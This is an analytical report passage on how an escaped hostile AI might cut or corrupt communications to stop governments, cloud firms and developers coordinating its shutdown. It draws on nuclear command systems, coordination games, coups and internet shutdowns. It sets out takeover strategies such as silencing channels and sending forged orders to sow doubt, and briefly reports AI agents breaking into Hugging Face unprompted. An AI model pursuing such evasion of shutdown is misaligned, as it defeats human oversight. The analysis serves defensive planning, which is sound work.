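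### Could the people who need to stop an AI use these channels?

The schemes put emergency services and government first, for good reasons. But if an AI had escaped, some of the most important messages would pass between an AI developer, a cloud company and data centre staff, and most of these people don't work for the emergency services or government.

Cloud companies and AI developers may have some access to priority calling. GETS is open to industry in critical infrastructure sectors, according to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service Eligibility*, and the US government counts information technology and communications among those sectors. An older list in DHS's *GETS Eligibility* includes computer centres and power stations, though it appears to have been written with local government in mind. Members of InfraGard, a partnership between the FBI and private companies,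 can also apply. A large cloud company could probably enrol its key staff. An AI developer might have a weaker claim unless it could show that its employees had a role in national emergencies. Both would need to enrol before the outage, and the companies they had to call would still need working phones.

Repairs raise a similar problem. CISA's *Priority Telecommunications Services* describes a programme, Telecommunications Service Priority, that requires phone companies to restore circuits first for organisations with national security and emergency missions. Hospitals and emergency call centres should be near the front of the queue. But a data centre that had not registered its circuits might wait behind them, even if switching it off was the most urgent job in the country.

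FirstNet and TETRA are harder for technology companies to join because they mainly serve public safety agencies. SHARES accepts companies that run critical infrastructure, but those companies need equipment and people who know how to use it. A police officer with a working radio could carry a message to a data centre in person. That might be enough if only one building had to be switched off and its staff could check that the order was genuine.

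Satellite phones are the most practical option for the companies, which need nobody's permission to buy them. A developer could give handsets to its security team and to the cloud companies it uses, and test them every month. The handsets have to be charged, switched on and in clear view of the sky, and each company has to know the others' numbers. Somebody also has to be ready to answer, as the delay in reading OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach showed.

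With these preparations, the first few calls would probably get through even in a severe outage. Those calls would be enough to ask for a shutdown, but not to exchange all the evidence investigators might need to identify the AI.

Foreign governments would be harder to reach through the civilian emergency schemes. GETS cards can be used for international calls if the user's organisation authorises them, but according to CISA's *Government Emergency Telecommunications Service (GETS) Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), calls get priority only on the domestic part of the route. TETRA networks are national, and emergency alerts are for a country's own public. Satellite phones and shortwave radio cross borders easily, but a president who wanted another country to shut down its data centres would more likely use governments' own diplomatic and military links.

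## Could military and government command links be silenced?

The communications systems that governments built for nuclear war are probably the hardest to silence. These systems, known as nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), warn leaders of attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. Their designers expected an enemy with thousands of warheads to try to destroy them when ordinary phones had already failed. An AI that wanted to cut people off completely would have to silence these links too, but a surviving link would help to stop the AI only if it reached someone who could act.

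### What the American system has to do

The details of NC3 are secret everywhere, but the United States publishes a fair amount about its own system in general terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says the system must detect and assess an attack, let leaders confer and plan, and carry the president's orders to bombers, submarines and missile silos. It must do all this during and after an attack on the United States. Some estimates say it involves 250 separate systems.

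The Department of Defense also requires the system to prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. This requirement can conflict with the need to get orders through, because every extra channel might also carry false orders. An AI that could not silence the network might still do harm by making crews doubt that their orders were genuine.

The links fall into four broad layers.

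| Layer | What it does | Why it might survive | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed command centres, with their own cables and radios | Run the forces from day to day, with the most staff and the best information | Some sites are underground or hardened against blast | They can't move, and enemies know where many of them are |
| Airborne command posts | Take over if the centres on the ground fail, and relay orders | Aircraft in flight are hard to find and hit | Few aircraft, which need fuel and rested crews |
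| Protected satellites | Carry speech and data between leaders and forces around the world | They resist jamming and the effects of nuclear explosions | Other countries are developing weapons that could disable them |
| Very-low-frequency radio | Sends orders to submerged submarines | Its signals travel thousands of kilometres and reach a short way into seawater | Very slow, and the submarine can't reply the same way |

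Two kinds of aircraft make up most of the airborne layer. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, gives the president and the defence secretary an airborne command post if an enemy destroys the centres on the ground. The E-6B, a modified Boeing 707, relays orders to submarines and can remotely launch land-based missiles. Trevithick (2026), in *Navy's New 'Doomsday Plane' Delayed*, counted four E-4Bs and 16 E-6Bs, and described the five-mile antenna that an E-6B trails to reach submerged submarines. The E-6B can also transmit on almost every other radio band, including those of the protected satellites. In its budget documents, the Navy describes this variety as a way of "maximizing the likelihood an emergency message is received".

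The system could therefore still work if most of these channels failed, as long as one of them carried the order. Disabling them all would also take very different kinds of attack, since an anti-satellite missile, for example, has no effect on a buried cable. But the channels may share encryption equipment, software or staff, so a single fault could disable several at once, and outsiders can't judge how serious that risk is.

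Warning systems follow a similar principle. Before telling the president that an attack is under way, officers check whether two independent sources that work by different physics, such as radar and infrared satellites, agree. An AI that falsified the data from one would still have to falsify the other or get into the system that combines them.

### Could a first strike cut leaders off from their forces?

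In the late 1970s and 1980s, American analysts argued about whether the Soviet Union could win a nuclear war by "decapitation", which meant attacking command links and leaders before attacking weapons. This is the closest historical parallel to a hostile AI cutting communications, because the attacker's only aim would have been to prevent a response.

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman missile launch officer, made the most detailed case that command links might be silenced. In *Strategic Command and Control* (1985), he argued that American planners had spent decades comparing numbers of weapons and had neglected the systems used to command them. By his account, a fairly small attack on those systems could have left thousands of intact weapons without coherent orders.

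The political scientist Paul Bracken doubted that forces without orders would do nothing. In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), he described how control would spread to lower commanders as an alert continued, and he compared the president more to a safety catch than to a trigger. Killing the president might then release an attack that nobody could stop.

Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary, studied the engineering of the nuclear command system and co-edited *Managing Nuclear Operations* (1987). His own work stressed that the system's vulnerability depended on what leaders would need it to do after an attack. A single order to retaliate might get through on whatever links were left, but fighting a limited war for weeks, while changing targets and trying to negotiate, would require far more of the system to survive.

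Much of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference in tasks. Blair could be right that an attack would have destroyed coherent command, and the Soviet Union could still have expected a devastating reply from a few submarines. Before attacking, Soviet leaders had to be nearly certain that no order would get out, and nobody could give them that certainty. An AI would face the same problem if one short order could stop it, but if stopping it took weeks of negotiation, the AI could leave many links working and still succeed.

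Another concern in the debate was that leaders who expected to lose their communications within minutes would be under pressure to launch before they were sure an attack was real. A government that expected an AI to cut its communications might likewise order a shutdown sooner, and on weaker evidence, than it otherwise would.

Some defenses against decapitation predated the debate. The US Air Force kept a command post airborne at all times from 1961 to 1990, and until 1991 it had rockets that could broadcast launch orders from high above the Earth. In 1981 President Reagan made stronger command links a priority. The United States then developed the Milstar satellites, predecessors of today's protected satellites, and replaced the Navy's older relay aircraft with the E-6.

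The Soviet Union feared decapitation too, and in 1985 it put a system called Perimeter into service. Leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the military's General Staff, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that broadcast orders to the missile forces. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed. The American airborne posts mainly kept a surviving leader in touch with the forces, while Perimeter also prepared for the leaders' deaths by giving others authority in advance. With such a system, losing contact with the capital can help trigger a response.

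### Ageing aircraft and new software

The attackers in that debate had nuclear missiles. A newer concern is that someone could disable command links through software alone. The age of the equipment makes such an attack harder in some ways and easier in others.

General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that NC3 was "robust, resilient, and ancient", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear C3 Upgrade Tops Modernization Priority List* reported. Parts of it dated from the 1960s. Old equipment with no connection to other networks is hard to attack remotely, but it breaks down more often and fewer people know how to repair it. An older edition of the Congressional Research Service's briefing reported that the Pentagon worried modern information technology had brought new vulnerabilities into the system.

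The United States is replacing much of its nuclear command system, which the Congressional Budget Office estimates will cost $154 billion from 2025 to 2034. Larsen (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, thought the system might look almost nothing like it did then within 20 years. If so, evidence about how well the old system would survive may not apply much to the new one.

The replacements are also late. The E-130J is the aircraft that will take over the relay to submarines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) that the Navy had put off its decision to begin production by about a year. Contractors were having to make existing communications equipment lighter so the aircraft could carry it, and the programme still had to carry out two assessments of how well the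 aircraft would withstand cyberattacks. The programme's managers told GAO that it remained on track but provided no documents to support this. Trevithick gave the new date for the production decision as April 2029, so the E-6Bs will have to keep flying for years.

Auditors have found unfinished work on software and cybersecurity elsewhere in the nuclear programme:

- The Air Force and its contractor have not settled the software design of Sentinel, the missile that will replace Minuteman, according to GAO.
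- The agency that maintains American warheads is at an early stage of finding the cyber risks to particular weapons and to the machines that make them, GAO found in a separate review.
- The Pentagon's inspector general began an audit of high-risk NC3 systems in January 2026, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026).

These findings make it harder to assume that NC3 links are safe from a very capable AI just because they were built to survive a nuclear war. The findings concern schedules, designs and missing assessments. They don't show that anyone could hack NC3 and silence it, but officials would keep evidence of a serious flaw secret.

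Hays and Miniero (2024), writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that Russian and Chinese weapons threaten the satellites NC3 relies on. They also worried that the Pentagon's move towards large numbers of satellites might not give nuclear needs enough priority. An AI would need to obtain such weapons, or take over the satellites' controls, to exploit these weaknesses.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) covers nuclear command in one short passage about miscalculation. A hacker who got into early-warning or launch systems might lead a government to believe it was under attack. The report came out of a July 2025 meeting of about 50 experts, who thought AI had so far improved hackers' existing methods without giving them fundamentally new ones. A background paper for the meeting said people still had to supervise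 AI models closely and correct their errors. That is out of date, because a year later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone directing them. However, Hugging Face was a much easier target than a nuclear command network.

The risk of miscalculation also gives an AI a reason to leave nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) alone. American officials regard an attack on these systems as highly escalatory, according to the Congressional Research Service, and a nuclear power that suddenly lost contact with its forces might suspect a first strike. An AI that wanted a few days' delay could start a war that destroyed its own data centres and power supply. It might still disrupt NC3 by accident, because the Pentagon is connecting nuclear command more closely with conventional military networks and wants to use more commercial systems. An attack on a commercial satellite operator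 could then affect nuclear forces.

### What happened when military links failed

Early on 23 October 2010, a fault disrupted the links between launch crews at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming and 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force. Five launch centres normally controlled ten missiles each and regularly sent signals to check their condition. An Air Force spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine that these signals had fallen out of step and blocked one another. The crews took about 45 minutes to isolate the problem. They transferred all 50 missiles to one centre, and four of the five centres soon rejoined the network.

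The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon cites hardware glitch in ICBM outage* (2010) attributed the outage to a fault in the underground cable system, while Pessin (2010), in *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident*, reported that investigators suspected a circuit board. The Air Force sent troops to inspect the sites, and they found no damage or sign of sabotage.

The military effect is less clear. The Air Force spokesman denied an outright loss of communications and said that the missiles' wartime capability "was never affected". Arms Control Wonk's *Out of Control* (2010) repeated a journalist's account that the crews could no longer communicate with the missiles. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, wrote that the crews could not detect or cancel an unauthorised launch for nearly an hour. These accounts conflict less if the crews' normal link failed while a backup still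 worked. An E-6B aircraft might have been able to launch the missiles even if the crews could not monitor them.

A Russian missile could have reached Wyoming in about 30 minutes, so a 45-minute failure could matter a great deal in a nuclear war. It would hardly be noticeable in a five-day response to an AI.

The Viasat attack came much closer to cutting off communications. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, attackers disabled modems that used the company's KA-SAT satellite network. According to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe lost service. Computer Weekly's *NCSC pins Viasat cyber attack on Russia* reported that Britain, the European Union and the United States blamed Russia, and that the main target was believed to be the Ukrainian military.

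Viasat said in a statement, reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation, that the attack had not affected the government users it managed directly. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, from NATO's cyber defence centre (CCDCOE), cites experts who claimed that the network also served Ukrainian forces. Both claims could be true if Ukrainian units had bought an ordinary service through another company.

Victor Zhora, then a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, said in March 2022 that the attack had caused a huge loss of communications at the start of the war. But that September he told the journalist Kim Zetter that the armed forces had mainly used landlines and kept the satellite service as a backup. If the later account is right, Russia disabled a backup while the main channel kept working.

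Ukraine began to replace the link within days, and the first shipment of SpaceX's Starlink terminals arrived on 28 February. Repairing the original service took longer. TechTarget's *Viasat confirms cyber attack on Ukraine customers* reported that the attack had left the modems unable to connect but not permanently unusable. Viasat still shipped almost 30,000 replacements by the end of March.

Starlink then became almost indispensable to Ukrainian units. By April 2025 Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals. During the worldwide Starlink outage that July, Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, reported at 10:41pm that the service was down along the entire front. It was working again by about 1:05am.

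Nobody replaced the lost link that night. Brovdi said crews flew combat missions without video and used attack drones for reconnaissance, according to Arab News' *Ukraine says Starlink’s global outage hit its military communications* (2025). Another drone commander said his unit had to postpone several operations. Oleksandr Dmitriev, whose company combines video from thousands of drone crews, warned that without the internet "the ability to conduct combat operations is practically gone". His warning is hard to reconcile with Brovdi's report that missions continued, though Dmitriev was describing a general dependence on the internet, not just the two-and-a-half-hour outage. According to Forces News' *Starlink outage cuts off Ukrainian frontline drone units during overnight global disruption*, the outage affected only parts of the front.

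Starlink failed again that September. Engineers were already restoring it about half an hour after Brovdi reported the failure, according to The Insider's *Starlink outage along front lines disrupts Ukrainian military operations*.

Russian troops lost Starlink for longer. They had been using it without permission, and on 5 February 2026 SpaceX cut off terminals that were not registered in Ukraine. Most Ukrainian users had registered in time and kept their service. OSW (2026), a Polish government research centre, reported that Russian units relied mainly on traditional communications for several days and that, according to some sources, this limited their activity. An adviser to Ukraine's defence minister said that by 9 February Russia was delivering large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front.

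In this real case of selective disruption, only one side lost a valuable service, because the company that ran the network could tell the two sides apart. The Russian units still had other radios and started to receive a substitute within four days. The cut-off seems to have made them less effective for a time, but OSW did not report that it left them unable to receive orders.

### Short orders and long conversations

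A nuclear launch order is only about 150 characters. Very-low-frequency radio carries roughly 200 bits per second, so it could send one in about six seconds, but a gigabyte of server logs would take about 15 months. The newest protected satellites provide up to 8 megabits per second, enough to send the same logs in about 17 minutes. The main difficulty with using them is that the people who have the logs don't have satellite terminals.

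The short order works because submarine crews have prepared for it. They have the codes to check that it is genuine, know exactly what it requires, and have rehearsed it many times. They are also expected to carry it out without debating whether it is a good idea. The manager of a data centre has no military receiver or codes, and would probably want to call the company's lawyers if an officer arrived with an order to switch everything off. A power operator would have practical questions, such as which hospitals were on the same line.

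Foreign governments would need persuading, which takes longer messages. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American staff took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode a message of about 3,000 words from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries set up the Washington–Moscow hotline the following year. Modern government links are far quicker, and close allies share secure networks that can carry video conferences. But a secure link doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. In February 2023, after an American aircraft shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

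An AI that failed to silence the command network might therefore still prevent much of the coordination that a widespread shutdown would need. Disrupting the civilian channels between governments, AI developers, cloud companies and others involved in the response would be enough. Presidents and generals could still talk to one another, but they would have less information to share, because most of the technical evidence would be in companies they could not reach.

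Governments could narrow this gap by sending soldiers to operate satellite terminals at the headquarters of a few AI developers, cloud companies and power operators. This might take a day or so within one country if officials already knew whom to visit, but much longer if they had to work out during the outage which companies mattered. The terminals would connect the government to companies with compromised computers, so the soldiers would have to keep the terminals separate from the companies' own equipment.

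### What could a military do alone?

Armed forces have their own radios, vehicles, aircraft, fuel and engineers, so they can send people to shut down a building without using the civilian network. If an AI ran in 20 known data centres in one country, commanders might need to send only 20 short orders to shut them all down.

People could still respond in time if the outage began late enough. In the earlier example, they need five days to respond and the critical window lasts six. Suppose the outage begins after officials have identified the AI and located its machines, and sending soldiers instead of telephoning adds half a day. The response would then take five and a half days, which is still inside the window. But if the outage begins while investigators are comparing evidence, officials won't yet know where to send the soldiers.

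A military could not easily replace that missing evidence, and soldiers who had shut down a data centre could not tell whether the AI had copies elsewhere. American bases also buy most of their electricity from civilian power companies, so a long grid failure would force them to ration power from their generators.

Acting abroad would be much more dangerous. A raid or missile strike on a foreign data centre is an act of war unless the other government agrees to it, and that agreement would be difficult to negotiate during an outage. A nuclear-armed state could act alone to set off the electromagnetic pulse that Vermeer considered, but his objections would still apply. Commanders with poor information might also attack the wrong country's machines, especially if the AI had supplied that information.

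Soldiers would need legal authority to enter private buildings in their own country. American law generally keeps the armed forces out of domestic law enforcement, although the president can make exceptions in an emergency. The soldiers would also need someone who understood the site, because the same data centre may be running both the AI and an emergency call system.

A military acting alone is therefore most useful when the AI is in a few known buildings in its own country and the companies that run them can't or won't switch them off.

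## Do people fail to act together when communications are cut?

A government that shuts down its own data centres suffers all the resulting losses and may achieve nothing if copies of the AI keep running abroad. It might still do it if it expected other governments to do the same. This is a coordination problem, in which each party does best by doing what the others do, whether that is acting or waiting. The risk in an outage is that everyone waits even though everyone would prefer to act together.

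Governments may fail to act together against a hostile AI even if each of them knows about it. Suppose ministers in two countries have both seen proof that the AI is hostile. If neither knows that the other has seen it, each may expect the other to wait. They need common knowledge, which means that both know, both know that the other knows, and so on without end. Two people who hear the same announcement in the same room have common knowledge almost at once, but it is much harder to get by exchanging messages.

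### Why more confirmations do not help

The standard illustration is the coordinated attack problem. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of an enemy, and either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. The first general proposes attacking at dawn but won't attack until he knows the second has received the message. The second sends a confirmation but can't be sure it arrived, so he wants a confirmation too.

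No number of messengers solves this. Suppose some series of messages were enough to make both generals attack, and take the shortest such series. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. If the plan ensures that neither general attacks alone, the other must attack even if the message doesn't arrive. But then the last message was unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that this was the shortest series that works.

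That argument assumes people need certainty before they act, but real people accept some risk. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that a similar problem can arise when people only weigh probabilities. The following example adapts that game to an AI shutdown, using the probabilities in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. An alarm about an AI has a 51% chance of being false and a 49% chance of being real. Only one official, Ana, finds out which. If it is real, her computer emails another official, Ben. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations, until the network loses one, which happens to 1% of messages.

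Waiting is worth 0 to each official. Shutting down is worth 2 if the threat is real and both do it, and −4 otherwise. They would then reason as follows:

1. If the alarm is false, Ana waits.
2. If Ben receives nothing, the alarm is about 99% likely to be false, so he waits.
3. Suppose Ana knows the threat is real but gets no confirmation. Either the network lost her message, or it delivered her message and lost Ben's reply. The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Ben is waiting. Even if Ben would act in the second case, shutting down is worth about −1 to Ana, so she waits.
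4. Suppose Ben receives Ana's message but nothing after it. His confirmation probably got lost, which would leave Ana waiting, so he waits too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. If 1% of messages were lost, the computers would send 100 on average before one failed, and both officials would still wait. *Faulty Communication*, a later paper on the game, found that the problem can persist among more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. This could happen if a developer meets its cloud company and a government meets its allies, but they never all meet together.

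### Why people often act anyway

Rubinstein called the example paradoxical, and few people would refuse to act after seeing 100 confirmations. Most would stop reasoning after two or three rounds of "she knows that I know".

The result also depends on the payoffs. If a successful joint shutdown is worth 10 instead of 2, and Ana expects Ben to act on her first message, acting without a confirmation is worth about 3 to her, so she should go ahead. If the AI threatens everyone's lives, the gain from stopping it could easily be this much larger than the loss from acting alone. Both officials might still wait if each expected the other to wait, so each needs a reason to expect the other to act, such as an order they had agreed on beforehand.

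Sending fewer messages can help too. Suppose Ana sends one message and Ben's computer never confirms anything, so she can't infer anything from the lack of a reply. There is a 99% chance that Ben has the message, so her expected payoff from shutting down is 1.94, even with the original payoffs. Ben can act as soon as he reads it.

An unreliable network is therefore less of an obstacle than it appears in the game. The more serious danger is an outage that stops Ana's first message from reaching Ben, or one that begins before either of them has any idea what the other would do.

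### Coups as a test

Military coups show how institutions behave when people are unsure what others will do, and they are a better test of this than thought experiments. Most of the army usually has no part in a coup when it begins. The officers who aren't involved have to choose a side within hours, and they could lose their careers or their lives if they choose wrong.

In his 1968 handbook *Coup d'État*, the military strategist Edward Luttwak advised plotters to control the main broadcasts and deny their opponents the means to organise. He argued that a coup can succeed with few active supporters if the rest of the state stays isolated and does nothing until it is over. An AI that only needed people to do nothing for a few days would benefit in much the same way.

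Singh's *Seizing Power* treats a coup as a coordination game among officers. They want to avoid fighting one another and to be on the winning side, so they try to support the side they expect the others to support. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* notes that people on the ground find it hard to tell whether a coup has a chance. Plotters can win officers over by making victory look certain, and a broadcast works well because every officer knows that the others are hearing it too.

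Singh drew on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. He found that success correlated strongly with the plotters' ability to project control. The causation may partly run the other way, since plotters who already have wide support can more easily capture a radio station. Sutton, who reviewed the book, pointed out that the case studies rely heavily on Ghana. But if Singh is right, plotters need to tell everyone else what to expect, as well as silence the government.

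Three failed coups show how much a partial loss of communications can leave intact. The times are approximate.

| Coup attempt | Who lost what | For how long | What kept working | Did the loss decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 20 July 1944 | Hitler's headquarters lost most outside calls | 2 to 3 hours | Nearly all other military and civilian lines | No, the plotters hardly used the time |
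| Soviet Union, August 1991 | President Gorbachev lost every line at his holiday home | 3 days | Telephones at the Russian parliament, foreign radio | No, others led the resistance |
| Turkey, 15–16 July 2016 | The government lost the state broadcaster | 3 hours | Private television, mobile phones, mosque loudspeakers | No, the president used another channel |

In 1944 plotters exploded a bomb at Hitler's headquarters in East Prussia and planned to take over in Berlin by announcing his death. One of them, Erich Fellgiebel, the army's chief signals officer, blocked calls from the headquarters. Hitler's staff also wanted calls blocked, to keep the news from spreading. But Hitler had survived, and the plotters in Berlin heard only confused reports. They did very little until about 4pm, more than three hours after the explosion, when the lines were reopening. The block delayed the plotters at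 least as much as it delayed their opponents.

The plotters of the 1991 Soviet coup isolated Mikhail Gorbachev in Crimea but left Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, free in Moscow. Yeltsin rallied officers and foreign leaders by telephone, and his supporters spread his appeals by fax and over an early computer network. Soviet television showed him standing on a tank. Commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed on its third day. Isolating Gorbachev had not stopped the response, because Yeltsin had enough authority to lead it.

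During the coup attempt in Turkey, soldiers made a presenter on the state broadcaster read out their statement. Within half an hour, President Erdoğan appeared on a private channel through a video call to a journalist's phone and asked people to go into the streets. Mosques repeated the appeal over their loudspeakers, senior commanders denounced the coup on television, and by morning it had failed.

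These cases suggest that someone trying to prevent a response gains little by cutting one channel if others still reach the people needed for that response. But all three coups also failed for other reasons, including Hitler's survival and the loyalty of many Turkish police and soldiers. We also can't tell from these cases what would have happened if everyone had lost every channel.

### What happens when governments cut the network

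Governments have also cut communications among their own citizens to stop them organising. Rydzak (2019), in *Shutting down social media does not reduce violence, but rather fuels it*, counted at least 400 shutdowns in more than 40 countries after the Arab uprisings began in 2010. He wrote that no government had afterwards given evidence that its shutdown protected public safety.

The best-known case is Egypt. Early on 28 January 2011, after three days of protests, President Mubarak's government shut down mobile phone service and almost all internet access. *The 'Kill Switch' as 'Suicide Switch'* (Gerbaudo, 2013) reports that 20,000 to 50,000 people went to Tahrir Square in Cairo on 25 January, and that more than 200,000 were in the city centre on the 28th. *Decentralization of Revolutionary Unrest* (Hassanpour, 2017) reports that the protests had stayed around the square but then spread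 across the city. Protesters had overwhelmed the police by 6pm that day, and Mubarak resigned two weeks later.

Hassanpour explains this with a model in which each person joins a protest once enough of their contacts have joined. Someone in touch with hundreds of people who are staying at home has good reason to stay at home too. A blackout removes most of those contacts and leaves the neighbours, a few of whom may already be in the street. Hassanpour also writes, in passages quoted in Keating's *How censorship can backfire*, that people who couldn't phone their relatives went out to look for them. They gathered in local squares and mosques, which gave the police too many places to control. Gerbaudo adds that the shutdown angered young middle-class Egyptians who had put up with the government until then.

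But 28 January was a Friday, and organisers had already called a large protest to follow midday prayers. Gerbaudo reports that some activists had expected a shutdown and agreed on meeting points. The crowds might have grown as much, or more, if the phones had been working. Many of the middle-class activists in his 15 interviews had struggled to reach their friends, so even a movement that grew during the blackout had more trouble coordinating.

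Syria's government seems to have used shutdowns more successfully. In *Pulling the plug*, Gohdes (2015) argues that the government had reason to combine shutdowns with larger military operations, because a short blackout would make it harder for opposition forces to coordinate. She compared daily records of people killed by the government with nationwide internet outages between March 2011 and September 2013. Killings rose sharply just before and during the outages, according to EFF, a digital rights group.

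The government may instead have cut communications to hide atrocities from the outside world. The Wilson Quarterly's *War in the age of the smartphone* reports that Gohdes rejected this explanation, partly because fighting also increased on the day before an outage. But she measured deaths, not whether opposition units could reach one another, so the loss of coordination is an inference. The government also may not have caused every outage. Edward Snowden, the former American intelligence contractor, claimed that American hackers accidentally caused the longest one, in 2012.

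Her later work found a drawback for the government as well. According to the Hertie School's *The connection between internet accessibility and state violence*, the government's violence was more targeted where it allowed more internet access and more indiscriminate where it restricted access. This fits the idea that an attacker who cuts off its opponents also loses information about them.

Rydzak (2019), in *Of Blackouts and Bandhs*, combined daily records of thousands of protests across India's 36 states and territories in 2016 with records of internet shutdowns. During shutdowns, violence increased more from one day of protest to the next than it normally did when the internet was working. He told HuffPost India (2019) that violence was roughly four times as high, but cautioned that the exact increase was hard to establish. The effects on peaceful protest were inconsistent. He concluded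 that people who couldn't coordinate replaced peaceful tactics with violent ones, which require less planning.

Officials impose shutdowns where they see or expect trouble, which makes the effects of shutdowns hard to measure. *A Bayesian Analysis of Collective Action and Internet Shutdowns in India* (Michael Collyer and Joss Wright, Global Information and Technology Controls Hub, 2022) used data from 2016 to 2019 and found that more riots on a given day made a shutdown more likely that day. As a shutdown continued, the number of riots fell by 0.08 a day, while protests showed no clear change. This undermines a simple claim that shutdowns cause riots, but such a small decline is poor evidence that shutdowns work.

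In Iran, people gathered during a blackout, but their protests still failed. The protests began in late December 2025 over the collapse of the currency and spread across the country. On 8 January 2026 the authorities cut off nearly all internet access and disrupted phone calls. By late that evening, NetBlocks, which monitors internet access, and the network company Cloudflare measured almost no traffic leaving the country. Huge crowds still came out on 8 and 9 January, many of them responding to calls to protest made before the shutdown. Security forces killed thousands of people, and the protests had largely stopped by the middle of the month. Internet access only began to return in late January. Nobody can separate the effect of the blackout from the effect of the killings, but they probably reinforced each other, as Gohdes argues they did in Syria.

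### Why stopping an AI is different

These studies make it unlikely that people would do nothing in an outage. They are weaker evidence that governments and companies could stop an AI, because a protest needs much less coordination. Protesters can help just by going to the nearest square, and they don't need anyone's permission. People trying to shut down an AI have to find particular machines, and they may need permission to act. An engineer may need approval from a manager, and a minister may need the agreement of a foreign government.

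The responders would often be in different cities or countries, so they could not find one another by walking into the street. They also might not know whom to blame for an outage caused by an AI, whereas a blackout by an unpopular government gives people a new grievance against an opponent they can already identify.

If Rydzak is right that people turn to tactics that need less coordination when communications are cut, careful and orderly action would suffer most. Shutting down every copy of the AI while sparing hospitals would require that kind of action. People who had lost contact with one another might instead cut power to a whole city or bomb the wrong building.

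Unlike crowds, institutions also have staff on duty, a chain of command, and often radios or satellite phones, so coups are in some ways a closer comparison than protests. But officers in a coup have more reason to distrust one another than most people responding to an AI would. An official is also unlikely to be shot for using a radio to respond to an AI, and one who believes that the AI threatens the country has little reason to wonder which side will win before joining the response.

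### Silence and false messages

An AI could also try to prevent coordination by sending false messages. Losing communications alerts people that something is wrong, but a forged report that engineers have already shut down the AI might delay their response without alerting them.

In the earlier 14-day example, people who suspected nothing had only two days to spare, so false reassurance that delayed them by three days would save the AI. An outage that caused the same net delay, before counting the effect of alarm, would fail because the alarm would make people respond faster.

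False messages can stop people from acting together even if nobody believes them. Suppose Ben receives an order to shut down, with the same payoffs of 2 for a successful joint shutdown and −4 for a mistaken or solitary one. He should obey only if he is more than two-thirds sure that the order is genuine and that Ana will act too. An AI could therefore stop him by raising his doubt to one-third, which it might do by sending him several conflicting orders.

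The 1944 plotters relied on the false claim that Hitler was dead. Major Otto Remer, who commanded the guard battalion in Berlin, believed it and sealed off the government district on their orders. He changed sides around 7pm, after Hitler telephoned him and he recognised the voice. A familiar voice is weaker evidence today. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million to criminals after a video meeting in which the other participants were fake. The network was working, but the employee had no reason to raise an alarm until he checked with head office.

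Even an accidental false message can take time to correct. On 13 January 2018, Hawaii mistakenly sent phones a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Officials realised their mistake within minutes but needed 38 minutes to send a correction by the same route. If the AI were still sending its own messages, people would have to decide which correction to believe.

Deception also has serious drawbacks for an AI. The network the AI would use to spread lies also lets people compare what they have heard, and one phone call between two old colleagues might expose a lie. The AI would have to know what each person already believed and keep its stories consistent. Deception might work best before anyone suspected the AI, when a forged clue could deepen doubts about who was responsible, like those that slowed players in RAND's exercise.

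Responders find it harder to resolve disagreements when one of them may be compromised. Suppose a ministry orders one data centre to shut down and another to keep running. When the managers compare their orders, they find a contradiction, but neither can tell whether the ministry sent conflicting orders or the other manager is lying. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem. They proved in the early 1980s that, without a way to authenticate messages, a group can be sure of reaching agreement only if more than two-thirds of its members are reliable. If the ministry digitally signed both orders, however, the managers can show each other the signed orders and know that the ministry is at fault.

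The defences against forgery take very different amounts of time. These are rough estimates for people who have already set them up.

| Check | Time it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Less than a second | An AI that controls the sender's computer may be able to sign too |
| Code word agreed in person | About a minute | Anyone listening can reuse it unless it changes each time |
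| Call back through an out-of-band channel | Several minutes, if someone answers | The other person may have believed a forgery |
| Messenger known to both sides | Hours within one region | Slow for questions and replies |
| Meeting in person | Hours within one country, a day or more between continents | Few people can attend, and they must leave their posts |

Meeting in person is the slowest way to coordinate, but it gives everyone in the room common knowledge of what they have agreed. A 14-day window may easily leave time for this, but a six-day window leaves only one spare day if the response takes five. If ministers added two meetings that each required an extra day of travel, they would finish on day seven, a day too late. They could save most of the second day by exchanging code words and satellite phone numbers at the first meeting and settling the rest by phone.

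## Can plans made in advance replace communication during an outage?

Governments and companies could also settle much of the response before a crisis, so that fewer messages would have to get through during one. They could issue standing orders, which are instructions to act in a set way if certain things happen. They could delegate authority so that people on the spot can decide for themselves. Or they could use shutdown on silence, where a system stops, without anyone having to send an order, unless it keeps receiving a valid signal to continue.

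### Standing orders

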